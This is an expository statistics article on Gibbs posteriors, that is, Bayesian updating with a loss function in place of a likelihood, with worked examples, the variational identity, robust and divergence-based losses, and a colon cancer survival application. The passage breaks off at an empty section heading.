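# Gibbs posteriors: Bayesian updating from a loss function instead of a likelihood

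## Bayes's rule, loss functions and the Gibbs posterior

A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity, updated on data using a loss function instead of a likelihood. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by a likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that value were correct. A Gibbs posterior replaces the likelihood with exp(−w × loss), where the loss measures how badly the value fits the data and w is a positive constant. This lets people update on data without a probability model of how the data arose. Researchers in statistics, econometrics and machine learning use the rule, often called general or generalised Bayes, and they disagree about whether the result is a belief or only a useful procedure.

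### Bayes's rule and what a likelihood requires

Write θ for the unknown quantity and x for the data. The prior π(θ) holds the probabilities before the data arrive. The likelihood f(x;θ) is the probability of x given θ, or the probability density if x is continuous. Bayes's rule combines the two into a posterior:

π(θ | x) = f(x;θ) π(θ) / m(x), where m(x) = ∫ f(x;θ) π(dθ).

The denominator m(x) is the same for every θ and only makes the posterior sum to one. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads two times in three, and one toss gives heads. The products of prior and likelihood are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the biased one. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7. Thomas Bayes's essay appeared in 1763, but Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas point out that the modern form of the rule is closer to Laplace's version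 of 1774.

The likelihood is easy to write down for coin tosses because θ alone fixes the probability of every outcome. Most quantities don't determine the probabilities of the data in this way. For example, a statistician who knows the median household income in a city knows that half the households fall below it, but not how probable an income of 80,000 is. To apply Bayes's rule, the statistician needs a full distribution of incomes for each candidate median, covering every possible data set. The posterior for the median then depends on the assumed shape of the upper tail, even if nobody is interested in the tail.

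Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, call this cumbersome. Their stronger objection concerns misspecified models, in which the statistician's family of distributions does not contain the one that produced the data. No value of θ then generated the data, and it is unclear what the posterior probabilities are probabilities of. They accept Bayes's rule when the statistician knows the true family.

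### Loss, risk and target

A Gibbs posterior replaces the likelihood with a loss ℓ(θ,x), which measures how badly the value θ fits the observation x. Examples are the absolute distance |θ − x| and the squared distance (θ − x)². A utility is a loss with its sign reversed. With several observations, the usual practice is to add their losses, which makes the loss additive.

Let F₀ be the unknown distribution that produces the data. The risk of θ is its expected loss under F₀,

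R(θ) = ∫ ℓ(θ,x) dF₀(x),

and the target is the value of θ with the smallest risk. The prior and the posterior are both about the target. Nobody has to guess the shape of F₀ to define it, and this is how θ gets a meaning without a model.

Bissiri and Walker (2012), in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, give the standard choices of loss, which are squared loss if the quantity of interest is the mean and absolute loss if it is the median. Under absolute loss, moving θ a small step to the right increases the loss for every point on its left by that step and reduces the loss for every point on its right by the same amount. The two effects on the expected loss balance when half the probability lies on each side of θ, which makes θ a median. Under squared loss, the slope of the expected loss at θ is twice the difference between θ and the mean,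 so the expected loss is smallest at the mean.

### The Gibbs posterior

Given a prior π, a loss ℓ and a positive number w, the Gibbs posterior is

π(θ) exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} / Z, where Z = ∫ exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} π(dθ).

Z is the normalising constant and plays the same role as m(x) in Bayes's rule. It must be finite and greater than zero for the posterior to exist. The learning rate w sets how much the data count relative to the prior. Other letters for it are common, and *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a recent application, uses η.

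The losses affect the posterior only through their differences, because a constant added to every loss cancels against Z. If two values start with equal probability and the first has a loss smaller by d, the first ends up exp(wd) times as probable as the second. With w = 1, a difference of one unit makes the first about 2.7 times as probable. As w falls towards zero, the posterior approaches the prior, and as w grows, it concentrates on whichever value has the smallest loss on the data. Choosing w is a separate and hard problem.

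Bayes's rule is the special case of the formula above in which w = 1 and the loss is the log loss, ℓ(θ,x) = −log f(x;θ). Then exp{−ℓ(θ,x)} is f(x;θ), Z is m(x), and the formula gives the ordinary posterior. For independent observations, exponentiating the negative sum of the log losses gives the product of the likelihoods.

What is the target under the log loss? The answer needs a measure of the distance between distributions, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions ν and π it is

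KL(ν,π) = ∫ log(dν/dπ) dν,

the average, under ν, of the logarithm of the ratio of ν to π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is infinite if ν gives positive probability to something that π rules out. It is also lopsided, in that KL(ν,π) and KL(π,ν) generally differ. Under the log loss, the target is the θ whose distribution f(·;θ) has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the data. If the model is correct, that is the true θ. If the model is wrong, the target still exists, and Bissiri and colleagues argue that the statistician can then hold a prior about it without pretending that the model is true.

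The KL divergence also measures how far a posterior has moved from its prior. The Gibbs posterior is the candidate distribution ν that minimises w∫ℓ dν + KL(ν,π).

### A worked example

Suppose θ can be 1, 2 or 4, the prior gives each value a probability of 1/3, the data are 1, 2 and 9, and w = 1.

Under the absolute loss, the distances from the value 1 to the data are 0, 1 and 8, which total 9. The distances from 2 are 1, 0 and 7, which total 8, and those from 4 are 3, 2 and 5, which total 10. The uniform prior cancels, so the weights are in the ratio e⁻⁹ : e⁻⁸ : e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.368 : 1 : 0.135. Dividing these three numbers by their sum, 1.503, gives the posterior probabilities. The calculation for the squared loss is the same, with totals of 65, 50 and 38.

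| θ | Summed absolute loss | Posterior weight | Summed squared loss | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.245 | 65 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 8 | 0.665 | 50 | 0.000006 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.090 | 38 | 0.999994 |

Both halves of the table use the same prior and data, but the favourite changes from 2 under the absolute loss to 4 under the squared loss. These are the median and mean of the data, which differ because the 9 raises the mean without changing the median. Neither answer is a mistake, because the two losses target different features of the population, its median and its mean respectively. Choosing between them depends on which one the person wants to know, and that can't be determined from the data.

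The second posterior is also far more concentrated. Its KL divergence from the prior is about 1.10, practically the maximum for a uniform prior on three values (log 3), compared with 0.27 for the first. Much of the difference comes from units, because squared distances are larger numbers and w = 1 leaves them unscaled in the exponent. With w = 1/12, the squared loss gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.25 and 0.68, roughly as spread out as the first posterior, and 4 is still the most probable value. Under a uniform prior, w changes how concentrated the posterior is without changing the order of the three values.

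Bayes's rule with a Laplace model gives exactly the first posterior, because the Laplace density ½ exp(−|x − θ|) has a negative logarithm equal to |x − θ| plus a constant. But using the model means asserting that the data follow a Laplace distribution, whereas using the loss means asserting only that the median is what matters. Also, not every loss corresponds to a probability model in this way. If we cap the absolute loss at 5 to limit the effect of any one wild observation, exp(−ℓ) levels off at e⁻⁵ however far x is from θ. The area under that curve is infinite, so no rescaling makes it a probability density for x on the whole line, although the capped loss is still perfectly usable as a loss.

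Two losses with the same target can also give different posteriors. Luo, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification*, give the example of yes-or-no data coded as 1 and 0. The log loss and any positive multiple of the squared loss both target the long-run frequency of ones, but the width of the resulting uncertainty intervals generally depends on the loss.

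### When the likelihood answers a different question

The gap between the two questions can lead to worse results even when a standard likelihood is available. Jiang and Tanner (2008), in *Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining*, built a small example with logistic regression, the usual model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome y from a variable x. In one version, x is −1 or 1 with probability 1/8 each and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 exactly when x is not 0. A logistic curve can rise with x, fall or stay level, but it can't be high at both ends and low in the middle, so the model is misspecified.

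The curve closest in KL divergence is flat and gives y = 1 a probability of 1/4 everywhere. The ordinary posterior concentrates on this curve as data accumulate. A classifier that predicts 1 whenever the probability exceeds 1/2 will then always predict 0 and be wrong a quarter of the time. But the same family contains a rising curve that crosses 1/2 at x = 0.7. With that curve, the classifier predicts 1 when x is 1 and is wrong only when x is −1, which happens an eighth of the time.

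The updating worked correctly. The posterior concentrated on the parameter value that minimizes expected log loss, but the user wanted few classification errors. Jiang and Tanner instead put the error rate in the exponent and treat θ as the label of a decision rule, with no probability model. The example is contrived, and a statistician who plotted the data would add a squared term to the model. A missing term is much harder to notice among thousands of candidate variables, as in the genetic data that interested Jiang and Tanner.

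### Where the rule came from

The idea that a posterior solves a minimisation problem is older than the interest in losses. Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, treated inference as a process that turns input information (prior and likelihood) into output information, and showed that Bayes's rule minimises the difference between the two, bringing it to zero. José Bernardo, one of the discussants, doubted that a log-likelihood measures information at all ("information about what?"). Zellner replied that the prior and the likelihood could be given different weights if they differed in quality, and that the solution would then no longer be Bayes's theorem. This weighting is close to the learning rate. Walker (2006), in *Bayesian inference via a minimization rule*, took up Zellner's observation and split the quantity to be minimised into a piece for the prior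 and a piece for the data. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, reached the same formula by a different route. Zhang studied estimators that draw θ at random from a data-dependent distribution, and proved bounds on how far the chosen density would lie from the truth. Zhang called any such distribution a "posterior", without suggesting that it described anyone's beliefs. Jiang and Tanner credited Zhang with laying the foundation, and complained that most statisticians had long overlooked the Gibbs posterior.

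Bissiri and Walker argued in 2012 that the Gibbs posterior is a way to update beliefs. They required that updating on two pieces of information in turn give the same result as updating on both at once, and proved that within a broad class of divergences only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, up to a constant multiple, does so. In 2016, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argued more generally that the Gibbs posterior is the only coherent way to update beliefs about a target defined by a loss, and that it is not an approximation to some more proper posterior. Li, Jiang and Tanner had noted more cautiously in *General Inequalities for Gibbs Posterior with Nonadditive Empirical Risk* (2014) that the Gibbs posterior may lack the usual interpretation as a conditional probability unless w times the loss is exactly a negative log-likelihood.

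The name comes from statistical mechanics, where a physical system is less likely to be in a state with higher energy. In a Gibbs posterior, the loss on the data takes the place of energy and 1/w takes the place of temperature. Zhang (2005) already used the term "the Gibbs algorithm" in *Localized Upper and Lower Bounds for Some Estimation Problems*. Econometricians reached the same formula without the physics, and according to Li and colleagues they call it a quasi-Bayesian or Laplace-type posterior.

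## What the loss specifies, and what can serve as one

The prior in a Gibbs posterior is a belief about which parameter value has the smallest expected loss, so the statistician has to choose the loss before the prior. How freely they can choose the loss depends on what they know about the distribution of the data. Bissiri and colleagues distinguish three situations: the statistician knows the true family of distributions, has a model that is only a proxy for it, or has no model.

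### What the prior is a belief about

When the statistician knows the true family, θ labels its members and the prior is a belief about which member produced the data. Bissiri and colleagues hold that the log loss is then the only appropriate loss, and the update is ordinary Bayes. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) repeats the usual argument, which relies on two properties. A loss on probability forecasts is proper if its expected value is smallest when the forecast matches the distribution of the data. It is local if it depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome. Apart from changes of scale, only the log loss has both properties. Properness is hard to give up, because without it the target could be a false distribution even when the family contains the true one. Locality is closer to a preference, and some statisticians drop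 it to get a more robust loss.

More often, the statistician has a model but doubts it. The prior is then a belief about the member of the family nearest to the true distribution in KL divergence, which is the target of the log loss. Suppose 99% of measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 1% from a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 25. The nearest single normal distribution has the mixture's mean and variance, 0.05 and 1.49. A tight prior on the variance around 1 would therefore be a mistake, even if a technician knows that the instrument's ordinary error has variance 1.

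The nearest member can also be an odd thing to have opinions about. For a normal model, those opinions at least concern a mean and a variance, but for a misspecified regression with twenty coefficients, it is much less clear what an expert's opinion about the KL-nearest values would be.

Without a model, the prior is a belief about whatever target the loss defines, such as a city's median income, because θ doesn't label distributions. Jewson mentions that Syring and Martin estimated the minimum clinically important difference of a treatment effect without a model. θ can also be a way of sorting items into clusters, as when Bissiri and colleagues group American states by voting record. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, see needing a prior only for θ as an advantage. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes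 Bayesian?*, doubt that the prior π has to be a belief. They treat it as a reference rule, which may record a default choice or a preference for simple answers.

The loss must have a minimiser, and some plausible formulas have none. McAlinn and Takanashi discuss the loss x²/(2σ²) for an unknown spread σ, which is the normal log loss for data centred at zero without the log σ term. Unless every observation is zero, this loss keeps falling as σ grows, so no finite σ minimises the risk, and the posterior shifts towards ever larger values as data accumulate.

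### Losses from robust statistics

Statisticians who worry about outliers have been designing losses since the 1960s. An M-estimator is the value of θ that minimises the summed loss on the data, and the same loss can go into the exponent of a Gibbs posterior. The absolute and squared losses are both of this kind. Huber's loss is a compromise between them. For a residual r = x − θ and a threshold c, it equals

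½r² if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − ½c² if |r| > c.

In the earlier example, the data are 1, 2 and 9, the prior is uniform on the values 1, 2 and 4, and w = 1. Under the Huber loss with c = 1, the summed losses for those three values are 8, 7 and 8.5, and the posterior probabilities are 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14. If someone mistypes the 9 as 900, all three sums rise by 891, and the posterior doesn't change because the equal increases cancel in the normalization. Under the squared loss, the original 9 is enough to give the value 4 a posterior probability of 0.99999.

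Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025) showed in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* that a small amount of contamination in the data has a limited effect on the posterior only if the slope of the loss in θ is bounded, as it is for the Huber and absolute losses. If the loss is also convex and the prior is uninformative, moving the posterior arbitrarily far requires corrupting half the observations.

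Making a loss robust to outliers can change its target. The Huber loss targets the centre of a symmetric population, but in a skewed one its target has no common name and depends on the threshold c. Marusic and colleagues show that a robust loss can make the posterior concentrate around the wrong parameter value, and they propose a correction. An analyst can also change the loss in order to move the target. If the loss per unit of distance is nine times as large for points above θ as for points below it, the target is the population's 90th percentile.

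A loss can also be too robust. Some losses, such as Tukey's, level off completely for distant points. Marusic and colleagues found that even corrupting every observation cannot break the resulting posteriors, and they consider this a defect. If a loss is capped at 5, its total over n observations lies between 0 and 5n, so the data can change the odds between two values by a factor of at most exp(5wn). If all ten observations were near one million and the prior gave that region almost no probability, the posterior would still give it almost none. Marusic and colleagues therefore suggest using only robust losses for which exp(−ℓ) could be a likelihood. That would rule out the capped loss, but it would also give up some of the freedom that made losses attractive.

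The prior can have a similar effect even when the loss has no cap. With an N(0,1) prior, the absolute loss and w = 1, n observations can't move the posterior's peak more than n from zero, however far away they are.

### Keeping the model and changing the divergence

Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference Using General Divergence Criteria*, prefer to keep the model, because it carries expert knowledge and people can interpret it. They instead change the measure of closeness between the model and the truth. They object that the log loss grows without limit as f(x;θ) approaches zero, so a few observations in the tails can dominate the sum. Under a standard normal distribution, moving one observation from 5 to 10 adds 37.5 to the log loss.

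Many divergences between the true distribution and the model equal an expected loss minus a term that doesn't involve θ. Minimising such a divergence is the same as minimising a risk, so its loss can go straight into the Gibbs formula. For the density power divergence, the loss is

ℓ(θ,x) = −f(x;θ)^α / α + (1/(1+α)) ∫ f(y;θ)^(1+α) dy, with α > 0.

The first term levels off at zero for improbable observations. With α = 0.5, moving the observation from 5 to 10 adds about 0.002 to the loss. The integral is larger for narrower densities, which prevents the model from achieving a low loss by concentrating its density on a few points. The integral also makes the loss non-local, because the loss then depends on the density the model assigns to unobserved values. As α approaches zero, the target approaches the KL-nearest member of the model family.

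Each divergence has its own nearest member of the model, so strictly the statistician needs a separate prior for each. Jewson and colleagues accept this and label their priors by divergence. But in their simplest experiments they gave every method the same vague prior, so they didn't have to work out what a real expert should believe about each target.

In one of those experiments, Jewson and colleagues fitted a single normal distribution to 1,000 observations from the contaminated mixture described earlier. The ordinary posterior accommodated the outliers by fitting the other 99% of the data less well. The density power loss with α = 0.5 captured the 99% well, and so did a loss derived from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A loss from the Hellinger divergence, which compares the square roots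 of the densities, gave a variance that was too small even for the 99%. They attribute this to small-sample inefficiency, although 1,000 observations is a lot for a model with two parameters.

Another simulation used a time series in which each value depends on the previous one, with added errors of widely varying size. The ordinary posterior gave predictions with an average variance of about 26 and missed the trend. The Hellinger version had an average variance of about 7 and did much better. But the test data came from the underlying series without the added errors, which favours a method that ignores them. The larger variance might have been useful for predicting the noisy series.

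The best argument for these losses is that if a model is within ε of the truth in total variation and utilities lie between 0 and 1, acting on the model lowers expected utility by at most 2ε. Yet a few rare events can make the KL divergence enormous for such a model, and the ordinary posterior would then give the model very little weight. The argument fails when rare events have very large consequences, as in gambling, where Jewson and colleagues agree that the tails matter.

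The robust losses give less precise inferences when the model is correct. The total variation and Hellinger losses require an estimate of the true density, which is difficult with many variables and makes the loss non-additive. The density power loss needs no such estimate, but in high dimensions every observation has a low density, so a poorly chosen α can discount most of the data.

Jewson and colleagues set w = 1 for all of these losses, arguing that each divergence has a standard form and so a natural scale. Their own formulas give reason to doubt this, because the alpha divergence at α = 0.5 is four times the Hellinger divergence. The two have the same target, but the exponents of their posteriors differ by a factor of four. Jewson's 2026 review instead treats the scale of a loss as something the statistician has to calibrate.

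### Utilities

A utility u(θ,x) measures how good the value θ is in light of x. Putting ℓ = −u into the Gibbs formula gives a posterior proportional to

π(θ) exp{wu(θ,x)}.

When the loss is the negative of a utility u, minimising −w∫u dν + KL(ν,π) is equivalent to maximising ∫u dν − KL(ν,π)/w, which is expected utility minus a penalty for moving ν away from the prior π.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use this kind of trade-off to describe decision-makers with limited resources, who balance expected utility against the information processing needed to decide what to do. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) derives the same exponential formula for a finite set of actions. There π is the agent's default policy, and the agent stays with it as w falls to zero. The resulting distribution gives the probability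 that the agent will choose each action and need not represent anyone's belief about an unknown quantity.

θ can also be a whole decision rule, for example a rule for assigning people to a treatment. Kato (2026), in *General Bayesian Policy Learning*, shows that maximising the welfare such a rule achieves on the data is equivalent to minimising a scaled squared error, up to a quadratic penalty. This gives a Gibbs posterior over decision rules.

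The arbitrariness of scale is especially clear with utilities. In standard decision theory, adding a constant to a utility or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change any preference. Adding a constant doesn't change the Gibbs posterior either, but multiplying can. For example, converting a utility from pounds to pence without dividing w by 100 makes the exponent a hundred times larger.

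### Information with no probability model

The formula uses x only through the loss, so x doesn't have to be data in the usual sense. The standard example, which Bissiri and Walker gave in 2012, is an expert who says that θ is close to 0. To apply Bayes's rule, the statistician would need a model of what experts say, giving the probability of this statement for each possible θ. Bissiri and Walker instead use the loss wθ², which already includes the learning rate.

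With an N(0,1) prior, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−θ²/2 − wθ²), so the posterior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/(1 + 2w). At w = 1, the expert's remark reduces the variance from 1 to 1/3. Observing the value 0 with a normal error of variance 1/2 would have the same effect.

The expert's sentence doesn't determine w. It is the same whether w is 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.83, or 10, which gives 0.05. It also doesn't determine the shape of the loss, since |θ| is also small near zero. The statistician could pick w by deciding how narrow the posterior ought to be, but then the formula adds little, because the statistician has already chosen the width. The formula adds a bit more if a single judgement, such as how far the odds between 0 and 1 should shift, fixes w and the formula supplies the rest of the distribution.

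*A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information* (Bissiri and Walker, 2018) proposes a rule for choosing w when there are finitely many possibilities. In its example, a bookmaker has set probabilities for a race between six horses when it starts to rain. Bayes's rule would require the probability of rain given that a particular horse wins, although the race hasn't happened yet. The bookmaker instead gives larger losses to the horses that run badly in the wet. To set w, the bookmaker writes down the losses that went with the original probabilities, then divides the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p log p, by the expected loss under them. If the six horses were equally likely and the expected loss was 2, w would be (log 6)/2, or about 0.9.

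Under this rule, the units of the loss don't matter, because doubling all the losses halves w. The reason for matching these two quantities is weaker. Bissiri and Walker observe that entropy is an expected log loss, but that doesn't show that the two should be equal. The rule also doesn't carry over directly to the expert and the normal prior, because the entropy of a continuous distribution changes with the units of θ and can be negative.

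A likelihood can also account for how the information arrived, but in the loss approach the statistician has to allow for this when choosing w. An expert who calls every quantity close to zero has told the statistician nothing, yet a loss of θ² with w = 1 would still cut the variance by two-thirds. Bissiri and Walker cite Bar-Hillel and Falk, who argued from probability puzzles that people need to know how they got a piece of information before they can choose the right model for it.

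Repetition causes a similar problem. If two experts make the same remark and the statistician adds the losses, the variance falls to 1/5, which is too low if both experts got the remark from the same article. Bissiri and Walker (2012) exclude such cases by requiring that nobody could infer anything about one piece of information from another. The statistician has to check this without a joint probability model, the usual tool for doing so.

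### Partial information and the colon cancer study

A loss can also leave out the part of the data that would be hardest to model. Bissiri and colleagues' main example uses survival times. In the Cox proportional hazards model, the death rate at time t for a patient with characteristics z is h₀(t) exp(β·z). The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the rate for a patient with z = 0, and the coefficients β, which are the target, measure how the characteristics raise or lower it. At each death, the probability that it was this patient, out of everyone still at risk, is

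exp(β·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·zⱼ),

where the sum covers the patients at risk. The baseline hazard cancels. Suppose three patients at risk carry 0, 1 and 2 copies of a genetic variant, and each copy doubles the death rate. Their relative rates are 1, 2 and 4, so the patient with two copies is the one who dies with probability 4/7. The product of these probabilities over all the deaths is the partial likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the loss. It uses the order of the deaths and ignores the gaps between them.

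Bissiri and colleagues had survival times for 918 colon cancer patients and 15,608 genotype measurements for each, all from one chromosome that earlier work had linked to survival. They set w = 1, a natural choice because the loss is already the negative logarithm of a probability. They gave each coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.5 because they expected modest genetic effects. Analysing the markers one at a time, they found strong evidence of an association around marker 10,000. The markers with the strongest evidence were broadly the same ones a conventional test picked out.

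Neighbouring markers are highly correlated, so this could have been one effect showing up many times. To check, they analysed 800 markers from the region together, giving each a 1/800 prior probability of mattering, or one relevant marker on average. They sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain of 100,000 steps and found overwhelming evidence for a single marker near position 10,200, and weaker evidence of separate effects in a couple of other places. This was a demonstration, and they had chosen the 800 markers using the same patients, so the second analysis doesn't independently confirm that the region matters.

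A full Bayesian model would have needed a prior for the baseline hazard, which is a whole function of time. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Efficient Gibbs Sampling in Cox Regression Models Using Composite Partial Likelihood*, write out the full likelihood, in which every patient's contribution involves the baseline hazard accumulated up to that patient's last recorded time. A common approach is to divide time into intervals and give each a constant hazard. Another is to put a gamma process prior on the baseline hazard, but Bissiri and colleagues object that the conclusions about the genes then depend on that prior.

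Bayesians could already derive the partial likelihood as the limit of full models with an increasingly uninformative prior on the baseline hazard. Bissiri and colleagues reply that hardly anyone relies on this argument, and that nobody knows how the limiting prior affects the study's target, the probabilities of different sets of markers.

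## The objective that the Gibbs posterior minimises

A loss and a prior don't yet determine a posterior, because the statistician still has to pick one distribution on θ out of all the possible ones. Bissiri and colleagues treat this as a decision. The options are the candidate distributions ν, and the cost of each is

w∫ℓ(θ,x) ν(dθ) + KL(ν,π).

The first term is large if ν puts probability on values that fit the data badly, and the second is large if ν is far from the prior. The two terms are added because statisticians usually assume the data are separate information from whatever went into the prior. Zhang called the same minimisation "information risk minimisation". Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, compare it to penalised estimation, with a whole distribution in place of a single estimate.

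### Why the first cost is an expectation

If the true distribution F₀ were known, we could compute the risk R(θ) of every θ. A distribution ν concentrated on low-risk values would then describe the target better than one concentrated on high-risk values, so Bissiri and colleagues would rank candidates by ∫R dν. Since F₀ is unknown, they use the loss on the data instead and add the KL term to keep the answer from straying too far from the prior. For a fixed ν, the summed loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations, while the KL term stays the same, so with enough data the ranking approaches the ranking by ∫R dν.

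They also cite von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms ranks those gambles by expected utility. Here the gamble is to draw θ from ν and incur its loss. In the running example (data 1, 2 and 9, absolute loss, a uniform prior on 1, 2 and 4), the losses of the three values are 9, 8 and 10, so a distribution with half its probability on 1 and half on 4 has an expected loss of 9.5. The loss at this distribution's mean, 2.5, is only 8.5, but using that instead would evaluate the distribution at a value to which it gives zero probability.

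The expected loss alone is smallest when all the probability is on the best-fitting value, and only the KL term prevents the Gibbs posterior from concentrating there. There is a separate dispute about whether choosing a belief is like choosing a gamble.

### The identity

Write ν* for the Gibbs posterior, and suppose that its normalising constant Z is finite and positive. By definition, the ratio of ν* to the prior is exp(−wℓ)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

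wℓ = −log(dν*/dπ) − log Z.

Now average both sides under any candidate ν with a finite expected loss and a finite KL divergence from the prior:

w∫ℓ dν = −∫log(dν*/dπ) dν − log Z.

Adding KL(ν,π), which is ∫log(dν/dπ) dν, puts two logarithms under the same integral:

w∫ℓ dν + KL(ν,π) = ∫[log(dν/dπ) − log(dν*/dπ)] dν − log Z.

The difference of the logarithms is log(dν/dν*), so

**w∫ℓ dν + KL(ν,π) = KL(ν,ν*) − log Z.**

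The candidate ν appears on the right only in KL(ν,ν*), which is never negative. To see this, note that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. Setting t = dν*/dν and averaging under ν gives −KL(ν,ν*) ≤ 0. Equality requires t = 1 almost everywhere, so ν and ν* are the same distribution. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the only minimiser, and the objective's minimum value is −log Z.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) credits this variational principle to Gibbs in 1902. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) credits Kullback with the case of finitely many values and Donsker and Varadhan with the general case.

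### Checking it on the example

With w = 1, the Gibbs posterior assigns probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090 to the values 1, 2 and 4. The table compares it with three other candidates.

| Candidate ν | Expected loss | KL from the prior | Total cost | KL from the Gibbs posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.31 |
| All probability on 2 | 8 | 1.10 | 9.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 on 1 and 0.8 on 2 | 8.20 | 0.60 | 8.80 | 0.11 |
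| The Gibbs posterior | 8.42 | 0.27 | 8.69 | 0 |

Z is (e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁰)/3, so −log Z is 8.69. In every row, the total is 8.69 plus the last column, as the identity requires. Putting all the probability on the best-fitting value gives a higher total here than keeping the prior, because it reduces the expected loss by 1 but adds log 3, or about 1.10, in KL divergence.

Alquier notes that the KL divergence of a point mass at θ from the prior is log(1/π(θ)). The objective for that point mass is therefore wℓ(θ,x) − log π(θ). A statistician who may report only a single value minimises this by choosing the mode of the Gibbs posterior, its most probable value.

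The same reasoning helps when the exact posterior is too hard to compute. Variational inference, a common shortcut, minimises the objective over a convenient family such as the normal distributions. By the identity, this finds the member of the family with the smallest KL(ν,ν*) without computing ν* or Z. But without Z, we can't tell how far that member is from ν*.

Under the log loss with w = 1, Z is m(x), the probability or density that the prior and the model together gave to the data. The minimum of the objective is then −log m(x), which is large when the data were surprising. For other losses, Z needn't be the probability of anything. It still summarises the losses, because −log Z always lies between w times the smallest loss and w times the prior's average loss. In the example, −log Z is between 8 and 9.

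### Small and large learning rates

The posterior stays near the prior when w is small because the expected loss adds little to the objective. At w = 0.1, the posterior probabilities in the example are 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30. Once w exceeds log 3, putting all the probability on the value 2 gives a lower objective than keeping the prior. At w = 5, the posterior probability of 2 is 0.993.

Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, show that if several values tie for the smallest loss, the limiting distribution divides the probability among them in proportion to their prior probabilities, provided these aren't zero. The prior still matters in the limit, but only for this division. Suppose the data are only 1 and 2. The absolute losses of the three values are then 1, 1 and 5. If the prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the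 posterior probabilities approach 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

With a continuous prior and a single best value, that value has probability zero at every finite w, but the posterior concentrates in smaller and smaller neighbourhoods around it as w grows. If the prior rules out the best-fitting region, the posterior also excludes it at every learning rate. Perlaza and colleagues show that the posterior then concentrates on the best values that the prior allows.

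### A cap on the expected loss

The same distribution solves a problem in which w doesn't appear. Suppose the statistician wants to stay as close as possible to the prior, but insists on an expected loss of at most c:

minimise KL(ν,π) subject to ∫ℓ dν ≤ c.

If the prior already meets the cap, the answer is the prior. Otherwise, suppose that some w gives a Gibbs posterior ν* with an expected loss of exactly c. For any other ν that meets the cap, the identity gives

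KL(ν,π) = KL(ν,ν*) − log Z − w∫ℓ dν ≥ KL(ν,ν*) − log Z − wc = KL(ν,ν*) + KL(ν*,π).

The last step holds because −log Z is the value of the objective at ν*, which is wc + KL(ν*,π). So every other candidate ν is further from the prior than ν* is, by at least KL(ν,ν*).

In this problem, w is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the minimum KL divergence rises as the cap is lowered. At w = 1, lowering the cap by 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the KL divergence. The cap and the multiplier determine each other, because the expected loss under ν* keeps falling as w rises (its slope is minus the variance of the loss under ν*). *Information from coincidences* (2026) describes the corresponding pair for log losses as conjugate variables, as in statistical mechanics. In the example, caps of 8.5, 8.42 and 8.1 correspond to w = 0.83, 1 and 2.38, and no distribution can meet a cap below 8.

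An established way to update a prior is to minimise KL divergence from it under constraints on expected values. This method is called minimum relative entropy, or maximum relative entropy if the sign is reversed. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, show that Bayes's rule is a special case. They start with a joint distribution for θ and x and require x to equal its observed value with certainty. The closest joint distribution to the original that meets this requirement gives θ its ordinary posterior. Adding a constraint on the expected value of some function of θ multiplies that posterior by an exponential factor, and they choose the multiplier in the exponent to satisfy the constraint.

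The cap and the fixed learning rate give the same answer on a single data set, but they can differ when more data arrive. With w fixed and an additive loss, the exponents add up and the order of the data makes no difference. With caps, the result can depend on whether the statistician imposes them together or in turn. Suppose the expected loss may be at most 2 on the observations 1 and 2, and at most 6.7 on the observation 9. Imposing both caps together on the uniform prior gives the values 1, 2 and 4 probabilities of 0.20, 0.55 and 0.25. Imposing the first cap and then the second gives 0.32, 0.37 and 0.31. The second update raises the expected loss on the first two observations to 2.25, above their cap of 2.

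Giffin and Caticha don't regard this as a defect, because the two procedures suit different problems. They imagine a factory whose loaded dice show a 2, on average, twice as often as a 5. Someone who buys one die and tosses it should let the tosses override the factory average, so updating in turn is right. An engineer studying the factory's whole output should keep the average in force and impose both constraints together. This is reasonable, but a user of caps then has to decide which old constraints still hold. With a fixed w, the old losses always keep their weight, but the user has to justify the choice of w.

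### Zellner's derivation and Bernardo's objection

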